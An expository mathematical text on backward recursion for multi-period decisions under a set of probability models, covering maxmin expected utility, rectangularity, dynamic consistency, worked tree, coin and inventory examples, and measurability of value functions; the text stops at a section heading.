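# Backward Recursion for Multi-Period Decisions under a Set of Probability Models: Measurability and Near-Optimal Selection

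## The worst-case problem and its backward recursion

Backward recursion, or dynamic programming, solves decision problems that extend over several periods. One starts with the last period and finds the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation that could arise by then. One then repeats the calculation for the period before, using these lowest costs in place of the last period, and continues back to the present.

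The textbook version takes every expectation under a single probability model. Often nobody has a single model they would defend. An investor may find that several models of price moves fit the same data about equally well and rank the available plans differently. Such a decision maker can keep a whole set of models, compute for each plan the largest expected loss that any of them gives, and pick the plan for which this largest loss is smallest. (A plan is a rule that fixes an action for every situation that may come up.) If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of models and $Z$ the loss that a plan produces, the number attached to the plan is its worst-case expectation,

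$$\mathcal{R}(Z) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[Z].$$

The supremum is the least upper bound, and it need not be a maximum. Suppose the set contains every probability measure on the outcomes 1, 2, 3, … and outcome $n$ has cost $1 - 1/n$. The worst-case expected cost is then 1, although the expected cost is less than 1 under every model in the set.

Carassus and Ferhoune (2024), in *Nonconcave Robust Utility Maximization under Projective Determinacy*, give an urn as the simplest case. It holds 100 red and black balls, of which between 40 and 90 are red, so the chance of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.9. A bet that loses 1 if red is drawn has a worst-case expected loss of 0.9, and a bet that loses 1 if black is drawn has a worst-case expected loss of 0.6. Holding both bets always loses 1, which is less than 0.9 + 0.6, because no single composition of the urn is worst for both.

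This is subadditivity, one of four properties of the worst-case expectation that Pichler and Shapiro (2021) list in *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization*. The other three are that a larger loss never gets a smaller value, that adding a sure amount $a$ to the loss adds $a$ to the value, and that scaling the loss by a positive number scales the value by the same number. Conversely, they note that on two common spaces of losses (those with finite $p$-th moments under a reference measure, and the continuous functions on a compact space), every real-valued rule with these four properties is a worst-case expectation over some set of models. Anyone who accepts the four properties on either space is therefore implicitly using a set of models.

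### Where the criterion comes from

The criterion goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. His loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules appeared in a 1939 paper, according to the entry *Abraham Wald* in MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics. According to the same entry, opinions differ on how much the idea of minimising the maximum risk owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

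*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) assumes only that the unknown distribution $F$ belongs to a given class. For example, an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods may know everything about the sampling except the share of defective items. For each decision rule $\delta$, Wald computed a risk $r(F, \delta)$, the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. A minimax rule is one whose largest risk over all $F$ in the class is no larger than that of any other rule. Wald claimed only that using such a rule seems reasonable when the experimenter has no probability distribution over the class with which to average the risks. The theory also allowed the experimenter to observe in stages and choose each stage based on earlier results, so it already included decisions over several periods.

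A firmer foundation came from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 black and 50 red balls, and the subject knows nothing about the mix in urn B. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn but prefer a bet on either colour from A to a bet on the same colour from B. No single probability fits these preferences, because preferring black from A implies that the chance of black in B is below one half, preferring red from A implies the same for red, and the two chances must add to one. A set of probabilities can fit them if each bet is judged by its worst case. If the chance of black in B may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on B has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for each bet on A.

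Gilboa and Schmeidler then ask which preferences come from a set of models in this way. The objects of choice are acts, which attach a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Several of their axioms are standard: preferences are complete and transitive, they are continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The two less familiar axioms are these:

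- **Certainty-independence.** If $f$ is better than $g$, it stays better after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state. The classical independence axiom allows mixing with any act at all, and so ignores the possibility that the added act hedges one of the two and not the other.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If $f$ and $g$ are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

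Their theorem is an equivalence. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a nonempty, closed, convex set $C$ of probability measures such that the decision maker ranks each act $f$ by

$$\min_{P \in C} \int u \circ f \, dP .$$

If the decision maker strictly prefers some act to another, the preferences determine the set $C$ uniquely. Gilboa and Schmeidler published this result in 1989, and economists have since usually called the criterion "maxmin expected utility".

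Setting $\ell = -u$ turns utilities into losses. The smallest expected utility is then minus the largest expected loss, so maximising the first is the same as minimising the second. Gilboa and Schmeidler make the same identification and take their axioms to imply Wald's criterion. They distinguish this criterion from Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which compares each loss with the loss of the action that would have been best in hindsight. From here on, outcomes are losses, and the decision maker minimises the worst case, which is a supremum over models.

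The theorem covers a single choice at one date, and its measures need only be finitely additive, which is weaker than what the usual theory of integration requires. It also does not specify how to update the set $C$ as outcomes are observed, so a theory for several periods has to supply that rule.

### Histories, one-step sets and kernels

One way to supply it is to state the set of models separately for every situation. Bouchard and Nutz (2015) do this for financial markets in *Arbitrage and Duality in Nondominated Discrete-Time Models*, and their notation also works for other problems. Each of the $T$ periods brings one outcome from a space $\Omega_1$. A history at time $t$ is the sequence $\omega = (\omega_1, \dots, \omega_t)$ of outcomes so far, and $\Omega_t$ is the space of all such histories. At time 0 there is only the empty history. After each history $\omega$, the decision maker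 considers a nonempty set $\mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ of probability measures for the next outcome, called the one-step set of models. This set may change with the history. For example, an investor may allow for more extreme price moves after a market crash than before it.

A model for the whole problem combines one measure from each of these sets. A kernel $P_t$ is a measurable rule that assigns to every history $\omega$ at time $t$ a probability measure $P_t(\omega)$ for the next outcome. Given a kernel for each period, with $P_t(\omega)$ always in $\mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$, one draws the first outcome from $P_0$, the second from $P_1(\omega_1)$, the third from $P_2(\omega_1, \omega_2)$, and so on. These draws define a probability measure on complete histories, which Bouchard and Nutz write as $P_0 \otimes P_1 \otimes \dots \otimes P_{T-1}$. The set $\mathcal{P}$ of multi-period models consists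 of all measures formed this way.

Without some measurability condition, the integrals that define an expected loss may not exist. A σ-algebra on a space is a collection of subsets that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. The Borel sets are the members of the smallest σ-algebra that contains the open sets, and they include nearly every set that one can write down explicitly. A function is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set, the points it maps into that set form a Borel set. A kernel is Borel measurable if, for each Borel set $B$ of next outcomes, the probability of $B$ is a Borel measurable function of the history.

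The space $\Omega_1$ is Polish, meaning that its topology comes from a complete metric and that it has a countable dense subset. Finite sets and $\mathbb{R}^d$ are examples. The probability measures on a Polish space also form a Polish space under the topology of weak convergence, in which measures converge when the expectations of all bounded continuous functions converge. Models are therefore points of a Polish space, so it makes sense to speak of choosing a model measurably as a function of the history.

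### A tree with two periods

None of this causes trouble when there are finitely many outcomes, and a small tree shows the whole method. The tree has two periods, and the outcome in each is "up" or "down". The chance of "up" is between 0.4 and 0.6 at every node and may differ from node to node. The final loss is 10 after two ups, 2 after up then down, 0 after down then up, and 4 after two downs.

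The calculation starts at the two nodes of the second period. Write $p$ for the chance of "up" at the node in question.

| Node | Expected loss | Worst $p$ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After up | $10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$ | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| After down | $0p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 4p$ | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Start | $6.8p + 2.4(1-p) = 2.4 + 4.4p$ | 0.6 | 5.04 |

The last row treats the results of the other two as final losses. The worst model therefore has chance 0.6 of "up" at the start, 0.6 after up and 0.4 after down. A forward calculation under this model confirms the value. The four complete histories have probabilities 0.36, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.24, so the expected loss is $3.6 + 0.48 + 0 + 0.96 = 5.04$.

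No other model in the set does worse. Let $p_0$, $p_u$ and $p_d$ be the chances of "up" at the start, after up and after down. The expected loss is

$$p_0 (2 + 8 p_u) + (1 - p_0)(4 - 4 p_d).$$

For any $p_0$, raising $p_u$ and lowering $p_d$ can only increase this expression, so we can solve the second period without knowing anything about the first. This works only if the three chances can vary freely of one another, a property called rectangularity. If the decision maker knew that the same chance applied at all three nodes, the largest expected loss would be only 4.72, and the recursion would overstate it.

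The recursion also reduces computation. The expected loss is linear in each chance separately, so some worst model uses only the extreme values 0.4 and 0.6. This leaves eight candidates in this tree. A ten-period tree has 1,023 nodes and therefore $2^{1023}$ such candidates, but the recursion solves only 1,023 one-variable problems.

Now suppose that after an up in the first period, the decision maker can pay a fixed 5 and leave instead of facing the uncertain loss of 10 or 2. The worst-case loss of staying is 6.8, so paying is better, and the value of that node drops to 5. The value at the start becomes $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2.4 = 3.96$.

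Distrust of the model does not affect that choice, because staying has an expected loss of 5.2 even at the most favourable chance, 0.4. It would affect the choice if the exit fee were 6.5. A decision maker who trusted a chance of one half would then stay, expecting to lose 6, while one who guards against the whole range would pay the fee. The worst model also depends on the plan. If the exit fee were only 2, the loss at the node after "up" would be smaller than at the node after "down", and the worst chance of "up" at the start would switch from 0.6 to 0.4.

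### The two forms of the recursion

For a fixed loss $\xi$, a function of the complete history that no action can change, the general recursion repeats what the table did. Set $V_T = \xi$ and, for $t = T-1, \dots, 0$,

$$V_t(\omega) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)} E_P\big[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big].$$

The dot stands for the next outcome, over which the expectation is taken. The value function $V_t$ gives the worst-case loss still to come as a function of the history. The claim to prove is that $V_0 = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[\xi]$, so that solving the one-period problems in sequence gives the value of the original problem.

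Nutz and van Handel (2013), in *Constructing Sublinear Expectations on Path Space*, prove a statement of this kind for continuous paths and call it the tower property. Taking the worst-case expectation as of a later time, and then the worst-case expectation of the result as of an earlier time, gives the same value as taking the worst-case expectation directly as of the earlier time. The equality holds at every path, with no exceptional set.

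If the decision maker acts, the value function needs a second argument $x$ for whatever past actions have left behind, such as an investor's wealth, or whether the decision maker in the tree has already paid and left. Let $g$ give the new value of $x$ after action $a$ and the next outcome. The recursion is then

$$V_t(\omega, x) = \inf_{a} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)} E_P\big[V_{t+1}\big((\omega, \cdot),\, g(x, a, \cdot)\big)\big].$$

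Nutz (2013), in *Utility Maximization under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time*, uses this form for an investor who chooses a portfolio $h$ in each period, so that wealth changes from $x$ to $x$ plus the gain of $h$ over the period. He writes it for utilities, with a supremum over portfolios and an infimum over models. Changing the sign of the utility gives the form used here.

The order of the two operations matters. Suppose the decision maker must guess the next move in the tree and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Either guess has a worst-case expected loss of 0.6, but someone who learned the true chance before guessing would have an expected loss of at most 0.5. The criterion puts the infimum first because the decision maker must guess without knowing that chance. For the same reason, finding a worst model and then acting optimally against it is unreliable, and Nutz warns that in general it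 does not produce an optimal portfolio.

Randomising can close the gap. Guessing by a fair coin toss has expected loss 0.5 under every model. Randomising is often allowed in work on *robust Markov decision processes*, the version of the problem in which the history matters only through a current state. For example, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), the decision maker picks a probability distribution over actions at each state. After rewards are changed to losses, the one-step problem is again a minimum over these distributions of a supremum over models.

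### What needs proof when outcomes are uncountable

Prices, temperatures and waiting times take a continuum of values, and there the step from one-period problems to the whole problem is no longer obvious. For two periods and a fixed loss, the claim is that

$$\sup_{P_0,\, P_1} \int \left( \int \xi(\omega_1, \omega_2)\, P_1(\omega_1; d\omega_2) \right) P_0(d\omega_1) \;=\; \sup_{P_0} \int V_1(\omega_1)\, P_0(d\omega_1).$$

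On the left, one chooses a complete kernel $P_1$ in advance and then integrates, whereas on the right, one takes the supremum separately after each first outcome and then integrates the results. Moving the supremum inside the integral in this way is valid only if three conditions hold.

**The set of models must split into one-step sets.** The left side ranges over all combinations of a first-period measure with a kernel, and a set of multi-period models specified for other reasons may not have this form. Pichler and Shapiro explain why it is delicate to define the value after each history as the supremum of the conditional expectations over such a set. A conditional expectation under a model $Q$ has a definite value only outside some set of $Q$-probability zero, and that set changes with $Q$. With uncountably many models, these exceptional sets can together cover the whole space, just as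 the points of an interval each have length zero but together make up the interval. The supremum at a given history may then have no definite value. Bouchard and Nutz avoid the problem by starting from the sets $\mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$, which give every history its own models.

**Each value function must be measurable enough to integrate.** $V_1$ is a supremum over a set of measures that is usually uncountable. A supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel, but a supremum of uncountably many may not be, and Bouchard and Nutz remark that their recursion does not preserve Borel measurability. If $V_1$ is not measurable in some suitable wider sense, the right side of the equation is undefined, and in a longer problem the recursion stops after one step.

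**Nearly worst models must fit together into a kernel.** By the definition of a supremum, for each first outcome $\omega_1$ and each $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a measure in $\mathcal{P}_1(\omega_1)$ whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $V_1(\omega_1)$, assuming $V_1(\omega_1)$ is finite. A rule that chooses such a measure for each $\omega_1$ is called a selector. Because it involves uncountably many separate choices, a selector chosen without care may not be measurable in $\omega_1$, and then the double integral on the left does not exist for it. The proof therefore needs a measurable selector. Without one, we know only that the left side is no larger than the right, so the recursion might give a worst-case loss that no admissible model comes near.

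These difficulties predate the use of the worst-case criterion in finance, and two of them arise even with one trusted model. In *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas and Shreve work through an example in which the decision maker chooses an action, a random disturbance with a known distribution moves the state, and the decision maker then chooses a second action and incurs a cost. The recursion minimises over the second action separately at each state and integrates the result. They show that this agrees with minimising over whole plans if the integral exists and a nearly optimal second action can be chosen measurably. If the disturbance takes only countably many values, the integrals are sums and the measurability conditions are unnecessary. Similarly, in the worst-case problem, if $\Omega_1$ is countable, every function of the history is measurable and any choice of one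 model for each history is a kernel.

Recent proofs still require checking the same points. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) reduces a worst case over whole trajectories to a chain of one-step problems by combining a rectangular set of models, an interchange of infimum and integral, and a measurable selection theorem. The infimum is over models because the paper uses rewards. The spaces are assumed compact and the data continuous, so the value functions stay continuous and a worst-case model can be chosen as a Borel measurable function of state and action.

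Bertsekas and Shreve describe a version of dynamic programming that avoids measurability requirements by using outer integrals, which assign a value to every function, measurable or not. The basic results then hold much as in the countable case, but the outer integral has more than one natural definition, and two of them can assign different costs to the same plan. The alternative, which they trace in its more general form to David Blackwell's 1965 work, is to keep the ordinary integral and allow only measurable plans.

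## Which sets of models can be treated one period at a time

The two-period tree was rectangular because the chances at its three nodes could vary freely. In general, a set $\mathcal{P}$ of multi-period models is *rectangular* if there are one-step sets $\mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ such that $\mathcal{P}$ consists of all products $P_0 \otimes P_1 \otimes \dots \otimes P_{T-1}$ in which each kernel $P_t$ takes values in $\mathcal{P}_t$. In an equivalent description by Bouchard and Nutz, a measure $P$ belongs to the set exactly when, however one splits $P$ into kernels, each kernel satisfies $P_t(\omega) \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ for $P$-almost every history $\omega$.

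We can therefore check whether a model belongs to the set one history at a time. Bounds on the chance of a price rise in each period can be checked this way. So can the requirement, central to option pricing, that the expected price change be zero after every history. *The Structure of m–Stable Sets* (Delbaen, 2003) gives the set of models that meet this requirement as a natural example. Conditions that compare different histories generally can't be checked this way. Examples include requiring the chance of a rise to be the same in every period, requiring outcomes in different periods to be independent, and limiting a model's total distance from some reference model.

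### Conditioning and pasting

Rectangularity can also be described without kernels, in terms of a decision maker who has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of models at the start and, after each history $\omega$ at time $t$, a set $\mathcal{M}_t(\omega)$ of models for all later outcomes.

- **Closure under conditioning.** If $P$ is in $\mathcal{P}$, then the conditional distribution of the remaining outcomes given $\omega$ is in $\mathcal{M}_t(\omega)$.
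- **Closure under pasting.** Choose $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$ and, for each history $\omega$ at time $t$, a model $Q_\omega$ in $\mathcal{M}_t(\omega)$. The pasted model, which gives the complete history $(\omega, \omega')$ the probability $P(\omega)\,Q_\omega(\omega')$, is again in $\mathcal{P}$.

If the later sets consist of just the updates of the models in $\mathcal{P}$, conditioning holds automatically. Epstein and Schneider (2002) point out in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that pasting is then the only substantive requirement.

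Suppose the later sets are the updates, there are countably many outcomes, and every model in $\mathcal{P}$ gives every history positive probability. Then $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular exactly when it is closed under pasting. Rectangularity implies closure under pasting because every one-step conditional of a pasted model comes from some model in $\mathcal{P}$, and a rectangular $\mathcal{P}$ contains all products of such conditionals.

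For the other direction, let $P_0, \dots, P_{T-1}$ be any kernels with values in the one-step sets. We start from a model in $\mathcal{P}$ whose first-period distribution is $P_0$. After each first outcome $\omega_1$, we switch to a model in $\mathcal{P}$ whose next-step distribution given $\omega_1$ is $P_1(\omega_1)$, and we do the same at each later time. Each switch produces another model in $\mathcal{P}$, and after $T-1$ switches that model is $P_0 \otimes \dots \otimes P_{T-1}$.

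Economists and mathematicians identified this property separately around 2001, and it still has several names. Epstein and Schneider took the term "rectangularity" from earlier work by Chen and Epstein in continuous time. Economists call the resulting criterion "recursive multiple priors", after the title of Epstein and Schneider's paper. Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker with observing, in a special setting, that rectangularity makes choices consistent over time, and Wakai with an independent version of their main result. Delbaen calls the property "multiplicative stability", or m-stability, and attributes another name, "fork convexity", to Žitković.

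The word "multiplicative" refers to densities. Delbaen assumes one reference measure and represents each model by the process $Z_t$, its density given the information at time $t$. A model that follows the one with density $Z^0$ until time $\tau$ and the one with density $Z$ afterwards has, at a later time $t$, the product $Z^0_\tau \, Z_t / Z_\tau$ as its density.

### Two tosses of one coin

A coin is tossed twice, and its chance of heads is either 0.25 on both tosses or 0.75 on both. The loss is 1 if the tosses agree and 0 if they differ. The expected loss is $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$ under either bias, so the worst-case expected loss is also 0.625. Adding mixtures, in which someone draws the bias at random before the first toss, doesn't change the worst case, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under the two biases, which are equal.

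After either heads or tails, the expected loss is the chance of getting the same result again, which is at most 0.75. The recursion therefore gives the value 0.75 at both nodes and at the start.

The model that gives an expected loss of 0.75 has a 0.75 chance of heads after heads and a 0.25 chance of heads after tails, so the second toss's bias depends on the first result. A coin whose bias is fixed, or changes between tosses regardless of the first result, cannot reach this loss. If its chances of heads on the two tosses are $p$ and $q$, each between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected loss is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which never exceeds 0.625.

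The gap also affects decisions. Suppose that after the first toss someone offers to replace the uncertain loss by a fixed loss of 0.7. There are four plans:

| Plan | Expected loss, bias 0.25 | Expected loss, bias 0.75 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Accept only after heads | 0.7375 | 0.5875 | 0.7375 |
| Accept only after tails | 0.5875 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 |
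| Always accept | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At the start, the best plan is to refuse the offer, which has an expected loss of 0.625 under every model in the set. If the coin lands heads, the same person updates each model and finds that the worst expected loss from refusing is now 0.75, so accepting, which loses 0.7, looks better. The calculation is the same after tails. This person therefore accepts whichever way the coin lands and loses 0.7. Anyone who foresaw this change of mind would take on an extra loss of up to 0.075 at the start to have the offer withdrawn.

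This happens because the person fears a bias of 0.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails. Each fear is reasonable on its own, but no single model in the set has both biases.

Epstein and Schneider rule out such reversals with an axiom called dynamic consistency. If two plans agree up to now and one of them will be at least as good after every possible next outcome, it must be at least as good now, and strictly better now if it will be strictly better after some outcome that the decision maker does not treat as impossible. The journal version, Epstein and Schneider (2003), compares the resulting theorem with the classical result that expected-utility maximisers are dynamically consistent if and only if they update by Bayes' rule. Under their theorem, decision makers who satisfy the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler after every history are dynamically consistent if and only if their sets of models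 are rectangular and they apply Bayes' rule to each model separately. The theorem covers finite event trees and assumes that choices after a history depend only on what can still happen.

Nutz and Soner (2010), in *Superhedging and Dynamic Risk Measures under Volatility Uncertainty*, prove a related result for continuous price paths. Stability under pasting implies that worst-case expectations at earlier times can be computed from those at later times. The converse holds if the set contains every admissible model whose expectations never exceed the worst case. Some such condition is necessary, as the two-period tree shows. Removing the model with chance 0.5 at all three nodes changes no worst-case value, because the models with extreme chances remain. But the set is no longer stable under pasting, because pasting two of the remaining models produces the removed one.

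Their version of pasting joins only models that agree up to the time of the switch. The coin's two models already disagree about the first toss, so the coin would pass that test trivially. Their separate assumption that one value function works under all models at once would exclude the coin, because after heads the two models give expected losses of 0.25 and 0.75, and no single number equals both.

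### The rectangular hull

In the coin example, the recursion gives the right answer for a larger set of models. Epstein and Schneider show that every set of models has a smallest rectangular set containing it. This *rectangular hull* consists of all products of the one-step conditionals that the models allow after each history. The recursion uses only these conditionals, so its result is the worst case over the hull, which is never lower than the worst case over the original set.

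The hull can be much larger than the set. Pichler and Shapiro count models in a two-period problem with $n$ possible first outcomes, where the decision maker combines one of $m_1$ distributions for the first period with one of $m_2$ for the second, independently. There are at most $m_1 m_2$ such combinations. The hull lets the second distribution depend on the first outcome, which gives up to $m_1 m_2^{\,n}$. With ten outcomes and two distributions per period, 4 models become 2,048. (Pichler and Shapiro use the word "rectangular" for the smaller set of independent products, which in the sense used here is usually not rectangular.)

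Another of Ellsberg's urns shows what kind of model the hull adds. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the decision maker puts the chance of drawing a blue ball between 1/6 and 1/2. One bet loses 1 if the ball drawn is red, and another loses 1 if it is blue. Their worst-case expected losses are 1/3 and 1/2, so the first bet is better. Before the colour is revealed, the decision maker learns whether the ball is green. If it is green, neither bet loses. If it is not, the updated chance of red can be as high as 2/3 and that of blue only 3/5, so the second bet is now better.

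Epstein and Schneider use this case against their own axiom. The hull combines any chance of "not green" between 1/2 and 5/6 with any updated chance of red between 2/5 and 2/3. It therefore contains models in which the chance of red is 1/5 or 5/9, although the decision maker knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case chance of losing becomes 5/9 for the bet on which red loses and 1/2 for the other. Choices are now consistent, but only because the decision maker has given up the sensible initial choice. The order of information also matters, because the original set is already rectangular if the decision maker first learns whether the ball is red.

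The recursion does even worse with a common measure of financial risk, the average value at risk at level one half, which is the mean loss over the worst half of cases. As a worst-case expectation, it uses all models whose density relative to a reference measure is at most 2. If a bet on two tosses of a fair coin loses 1 when both are heads and nothing otherwise, its average value at risk at the start is 0.5. One admissible model gives HH, HT, TH and TT the probabilities 0.25, 0, 0.375 and 0.375, so a second head is certain after a first. Another model makes the first head certain. The recursion combines the two and gives 1, the largest possible loss.

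Pichler and Shapiro show that at level $\alpha$, after any history whose reference probability is at most $\alpha$, the updated worst case is also the largest loss still possible. *Multi-currency reserving for coherent risk measures* (2017) expresses the gap as a difference in an insurer's reserves. The reserve computed by recursion is at least as large as the one computed directly, and the two are equal exactly when Delbaen's m-stability holds.

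### When the two calculations agree anyway

Rectangularity makes the direct and the recursive value equal for every loss, but a weaker condition may be enough in a particular problem. Suppose that a decision maker knows only the range and the mean of the second outcome, and that the loss is a convex function of that outcome. Then, as Pichler and Shapiro observe, the worst distribution always puts all its weight on the two ends of the range. This distribution is the same after every first outcome, so letting it depend on the first outcome does not increase the worst-case expected loss, and the two values are equal.

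Even when backward recursion gives the same optimal value as the original problem, a plan that is optimal at the start may not remain optimal later. Suppose the probability of "up" can be anything from 0 to 1. After "up" the loss is 5, and after "down" one can choose to lose 1 or 3. This set of models is rectangular, and both plans have a worst-case expected loss of 5, so even the plan to lose 3 is optimal at the start. It is no longer optimal after "down", where losing 1 is better. For time consistency, Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello (2021), in *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore require that the worst-case expectation split into one-period steps and that it rise strictly whenever the loss rises somewhere that matters.

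Xin and Goldberg (2013), in *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, ask whether a warehouse manager will stick to the original ordering policy. The manager restocks at the start of each period and cannot return goods. Demand is independent across periods, and the manager knows its range, mean and variance in each period. In the *static* problem, the manager fixes a policy at the start and evaluates it against the worst combination of independent demand distributions. In the *recursive* problem, the manager recomputes the worst case in each period. The problem is *weakly* time consistent if some policy is optimal in both, and *strongly* so if every optimal static policy is also optimal in the recursive problem.

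In one of their examples the manager starts with 10 units and ordering is free. First-period demand has range 1 to 3, mean 2 and standard deviation 1, which forces it to be 1 or 3 with equal chances. Each unsold unit costs 2 in that period, so the expected cost is 16, and either 9 or 7 units remain. Second-period demand has mean 8 and standard deviation 2, and every unit of surplus or shortage costs 1. The worst expected cost of holding $x$ units is then

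$$\sqrt{(x-8)^2 + 4}.$$

A manager who has 7 units left and recomputes will order one more, because doing so lowers the cost from $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ to 2. With 9 units, the manager cannot lower the cost. The recursive value is $16 + (\sqrt{5} + 2)/2 \approx 18.12$.

The optimal static policy leaves the stock at 7. Demand must follow the same distribution whether 9 or 7 units remain, and no distribution is worst for both, so a lower cost at one stock level partly offsets a higher cost at the other. Their average cost is at most 2, and the static worst-case total is 18. Ordering the extra unit would weaken this offset and raise that total to about 18.06. The problem is therefore not even weakly time consistent.

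In another example, both calculations give the same orders but different values, 5 and $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$. A manager who only needs to know what to order can therefore use the recursion, even though rectangularity fails. This is consistent with Rahimian and colleagues' condition, which concerns the criterion as a whole, because Xin and Goldberg look only at the optimal policies of one problem.

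Xin and Goldberg also find conditions under which the recursion is safe. Suppose the best stock level for each period, taken alone, never falls from one period to the next, and the initial stock is not above the first level. The manager can then reach the best level in every period, whatever past demand was, so letting the distribution depend on past demand does not raise the worst-case expected cost. The same policy is optimal in both problems, with the same value.

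Strong consistency holds if the manager starts with no stock, demand has no upper limit, and the ratio of its variance to its squared mean is large enough. The threshold is the ratio of shortage cost to holding cost, both adjusted for the cost of ordering now or later. Under these conditions, the manager holds no stock and fills orders as they arrive under every optimal policy.

### States and actions

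Much of the work on rectangularity concerns robust Markov decision processes, where a model consists of a distribution $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ of the next state for each current state $s$ and action $a$. The worst model is usually described as the choice of an opponent called *nature*, so we must specify what nature has observed when it chooses.

Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, studied sets in 2005 that are rectangular by state and action. There is a separate set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each pair, and nature may combine their members freely. It is as if nature chose the distribution after seeing both the state and the action. With a cost $c(s,a)$ and $V'$ as the value function of the next period, one step of the recursion is

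$$V(s) = \inf_a \; \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \big( c(s,a) + E_p[V'] \big).$$

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) analysed sets that are rectangular by state only. For each state there is a set $\mathcal{P}(s)$ whose members are whole families $(p_a)$, with one distribution for each action. Choices in different states are still free, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Nature sees the state and the probabilities $\pi(a)$ with which the decision maker will act, but not the action that results:

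$$V(s) = \inf_\pi \; \sup_{(p_a) \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \; \sum_a \pi(a) \big( c(s,a) + E_{p_a}[V'] \big).$$

The two kinds of rectangularity give different results in the guessing game from the two-period tree. The chance of "up" there was the same whichever guess was made, so the set was rectangular by state, and tossing a fair coin cut the worst-case loss from 0.6 to 0.5. If the chance of "up" may instead be 0.4 when the guess is "up" and 0.6 when the guess is "down", the set is rectangular by state and action. Every guess then has a worst-case loss of 0.6, and randomising does not reduce it. Rectangularity by state and action is needlessly pessimistic when, as here, actions cannot influence the uncertain event.

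Neither version can express the coin with a fixed bias, because the state would have to record the first toss, and the fixed bias would then link the distributions in different states. Neither version covers problems in which nature must use the same distribution on every visit to a state. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, also describe these problems, and Xin and Goldberg note that such problems are generally intractable.

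### Is the larger worst case justified?

The obvious objection to using the hull is that it means guarding against models nobody believes in. The coin whose bias depends on the last toss and the urn with the wrong number of red balls are two such models, and both raise the worst case.

Epstein and Schneider reply by distinguishing two sets. The first contains the probability laws that the decision maker considers possible. The second appears in the formula that describes the decision maker's choices, and it also reflects reasoning, including backward induction. Only the second set has to be rectangular, and the hull is the smallest rectangular enlargement of the first. They add that without dynamic consistency, a theory does not predict behaviour until one specifies how conflicts between earlier and later preferences are resolved. They also point out that many applied models start from one-step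 sets anyway, such as a random walk whose chance of an upward step lies in a fixed interval and may vary within it from one history to the next.

This is a good defence of models that start from one-step sets, but it is weaker when the hull is added afterwards. With the hull, the coin tosser no longer changes their mind. They accept the fixed loss of 0.7 from the start, even though refusing is better under every law they consider possible.

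Epstein and Schneider's example of a harmless enlargement is also open to doubt. It starts from all models whose relative entropy with respect to a reference model $P$ is at most $r$, where relative entropy is the expected log-likelihood ratio between a model and the reference, taken under the model. They see no intuitive choice that using the hull of this set would overturn, but admit they cannot prove that none exists. However, a model can push the probability of an unlikely history almost to zero while adding little relative entropy. It can then distort what follows almost arbitrarily, because the distortion's contribution to relative entropy is weighted by the model's probability of reaching that history. If $r = 0.1$ and relative entropy is measured over the whole horizon, the one-step set is practically unrestricted after every history with a probability below about 0.095 under $P$.

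Changing the criterion may not avoid the problem. The *smooth ambiguity* model replaces the worst case with a weighted average over models that gives extra weight to bad results. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find that if choices must ignore what can no longer happen, dynamic consistency in this model also depends on a condition similar to rectangularity.

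Another option is to require less consistency. In the robust control models of Hansen and Sargent, as Epstein and Schneider reconstruct them, the initial set is the entropy set itself, without enlargement. The decision maker finds the optimal plan and a worst model for it. After each history, the decision maker keeps only the updated models that are no further from the reference model than the updated worst model is. There is then no reason to abandon the original plan, although comparisons between other plans may still reverse.

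A similar rule would solve the coin tosser's problem. The equal mixture of the two biases is one of the worst models for the plan of refusing. If the person keeps only the update of this mixture, the expected loss from refusing is 0.625 after either outcome, so the offer of 0.7 stays unattractive. But the later sets then depend on the plan, so they are unknown until the problem has been solved from the start. A backward recursion needs them before its first step.

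## Why value functions stop being Borel, and how analytic sets help

Even when the set of models is rectangular, the recursion can continue only if each value function can be integrated. A bounded Borel loss can be integrated, but the value function one step earlier may not be Borel.

### A supremum is a projection

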